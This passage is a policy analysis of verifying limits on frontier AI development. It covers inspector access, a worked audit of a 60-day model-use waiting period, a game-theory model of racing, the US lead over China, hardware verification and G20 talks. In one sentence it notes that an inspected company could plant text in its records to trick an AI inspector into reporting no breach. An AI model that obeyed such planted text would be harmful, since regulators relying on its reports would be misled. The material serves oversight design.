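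A government could give its own staff a similar role in AI companies. Fist and colleagues propose letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, place staff inside frontier companies, and giving it a budget of at least $84 million a year. To reassure companies about leaks, officials could borrow some of METR's precautions, such as giving each unreleased model a codename and letting only the researchers evaluating a model see its output (METR, 2026).

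Even with better access, it may be unclear what an evaluator is checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies seldom make clear, falsifiable safety claims and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for a ceiling on risk, but it matters less for a waiting period or a compute quota, since an inspector can check when staff used a model without deciding whether the model is safe.

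### Checking a waiting period

Suppose a company finishes training a model, B, on 1 March. For 60 days, until 30 April, the law bars the company from using B to improve future models. The company may still use B for safety and security work, but only urgent security repairs from that work may go into future models before the 60 days end. It may use an older model, A, for any research. In May, an inspector uses an account like an employee's to check whether the company complied.

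The access logs list 40,000 sessions with B, along with who opened each one and why. If 1 percent of the sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten broke it, the chance would be about 7 percent. The inspector therefore begins with the sessions of people who used B and changed the next model's training code during the wait. An AI system can screen the other sessions. The AI Futures Project points out that AI auditors are well suited to confidential material because people can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards.

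The inspector then uses the compute accounts to check whether the logs are complete. B had 500 chips for 60 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Logged sessions account for 612,000 of those, and the chips were idle for another 72,000. That leaves 36,000 chip-hours of unlogged use, enough for about 2,350 sessions of average length. Engineers attribute this use to crashed jobs but produce crash reports for only 24,000 chip-hours, leaving 12,000 unexplained. The inspector also checks who copied B's weights, because a second copy running on other chips would not appear in these figures.

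The code history shows what reached the next model. Three changes from before 30 April stand out:

- **A grading program:** B wrote it for safety tests, and on 28 March the training team started using it to score the next model's answers.
- **A fix to the training code:** A made the change on 9 April. Two days earlier, the researcher who assigned the task had asked B about the same fault in a session labelled "safety testing".
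- **A security repair:** B urgently fixed a flaw in the software that schedules jobs, and training then ran 3 percent faster.

The grading program is a clear breach, whatever the team's motives, because B's work went directly into training during the wait. The code history records the date.

The fix to the training code is harder to judge. In an interview, the researcher says the idea came from a published paper and that B only confirmed it. A planning note from 20 February describes the same fix, which supports this account. But an unfinished version of B could have suggested the idea in February, and this law doesn't cover the period before training ends. Without the note, the inspector might never find out where the idea came from, since the researcher may honestly not remember.

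The security repair was legal, but it also sped up work on future models. The law could let the company keep the repair but require it to report the speedup. Undoing the repair would make the company less secure just to slow that work down again.

Better records would settle some of these questions. The law could require staff to state the purpose of a session before it starts, and could bar people who train the next model from using B unsupervised. It could also treat unexplained computing above a set share as a violation, so that a company could not benefit from poor logs. Someone could still read B's answer to a permitted question and later use the idea elsewhere. If ideas from B's answers appeared in one team's other work twenty times, that would justify a closer look, though a single case would prove little.

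### When a rival faces the same choice

Even if inspections work at home, a government may hesitate to restrict its own companies while a rival country's companies carry on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage, *r*, to both players. The table shows one player's result.

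| The player's choice | The rival starts | The rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Start, if damage adds up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Start, if a second loop adds no damage | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold off | −*r* | 0 |

If damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. When *r* is 1/4, both players start and both gain. When *r* is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both end up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. When *r* is 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so both should hold off.

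The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore applies only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. People who think self-improvement is far more dangerous than that can't use this version of the game to argue that competition forces them to start.

Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that a second loop adds no danger, as would be true if either every such loop would end in disaster or none would. If *r* is 3/2, a player should hold off if the rival does, but start if the rival starts, because starting then brings a benefit without adding danger. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each might if they expected the other to. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions.

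In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so inspectors have to catch violations and the penalty has to outweigh the gain. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to comply as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections mainly provide reassurance and need not be perfect. A player should hold off as long as the chance that its rival starts is below one in three if *r* is 3/2, or below two in three if *r* is 3.

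In the model, both sides agree on *r*. If one government believes it is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2, the first will want to start however good the inspections are. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to choose a number. Real governments would also make the decision many times, not once. The AI Futures Project suggests that trusted risk assessments could let rivals slow down in small steps, each waiting for the other to follow, although any company could still abandon the slowdown.

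### The American lead over China

How long the US could slow down alone depends partly on its lead over China. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that lead at about four to eight months in raw capability. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if the US halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so it would slow without new ones.

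The extra time depends on keeping China from using American work. Chinese companies could continue to learn from models already on sale, and a waiting period would not stop American companies from releasing new ones. The AI Futures Project also says that American companies are far from secure against foreign government spies. If China can steal the best models soon after they are built, racing ahead gives it better models to steal. In that case, the US could end up with a larger lead by slowing down while it improves security.

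The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees less room, since its estimate of six months is half as long. Fist and colleagues warn that rules enforced only at home may put American companies at a disadvantage. By contrast, Parrack argues that an advantage in computing power could let American companies regain a lost lead.

Most speed limits would use up the US lead more slowly than a halt would. If the US and China would otherwise advance at the same rate, and a limit halved only the American pace, the US would lose half a month of its lead every month, so a lead of four to eight months would last eight to 16 months. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a four-month lead but not an eight-month one.

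The AI Futures Project says the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but that would work only if officials noticed in time. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend that intelligence agencies do more to track Chinese AI development, and that officials help companies prevent distillation by foreign rivals.

### Verification built into chips and data centres

An agreement between rivals would need equipment that neither side could easily fool. Fist and colleagues describe four approaches:

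- **Metering:** instruments in a data centre record limited data, such as how much power it draws.
- **Chip mechanisms:** secure hardware inside a chip reports facts about the code it runs.
- **Spot checks:** an automatic system re-runs a small share of the work to see whether the results match.
- **AI inspectors:** a trusted AI system examines secret records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then loses its memory.

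A power meter can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, because training usually draws more power, in large coordinated peaks. Nobody knows whether this would still work if the operator tried to disguise the pattern. Like other chip monitoring, power metering can't show whether the chips are running a research agent or a model that serves customers.

Spot checks can deter cheating without covering everything. If 100 jobs are falsified, inspectors who re-run 1 percent of all jobs have a 63 percent chance of checking at least one of them. An AI inspector could also look at the purpose of the work, but the inspected party might plant text in its records that tricks the inspector into reporting nothing wrong. Fist and colleagues would combine several methods and compare the results.

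Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a new licence to continue, or work only with a fixed group of other chips. They acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready. Chip registries, identity checks on buyers and supply-chain audits need less new technology. They could help to find chips outside the system, which matters because meters can't detect a breach in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

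By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. A rack of advanced chips for testing can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to fund prototypes, offer prizes and build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. They admit that American involvement might make other governments trust the equipment less, but they think speed matters more.

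Without better tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing.

### Talks with China and the Manchester Compact

The US and China already have an official dialogue on AI. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues recommended using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. They also want countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also calls for coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

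Joint inspections would probably take longer to arrange than domestic ones. The US government could choose its own auditors for domestic inspections, but for joint ones the two governments would have to agree on whom to trust and how much to show them. The AI Futures Project expects that each government might demand deeper access than a domestic rule would require, including proof of how the other's companies divide their computing power. That access could reveal secrets that both sides want to protect.

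Britain has proposed a broader forum, the G20. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

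The G20 includes both the US and China, so the compact could give them a shared set of principles even if their own talks stall. But the group works by consensus and has no inspectors. For the independent checks to constrain a rival, members would have to decide who carries them out and whether these inspectors may enter a company's data centres, read its logs and report a breach without the host government's permission.
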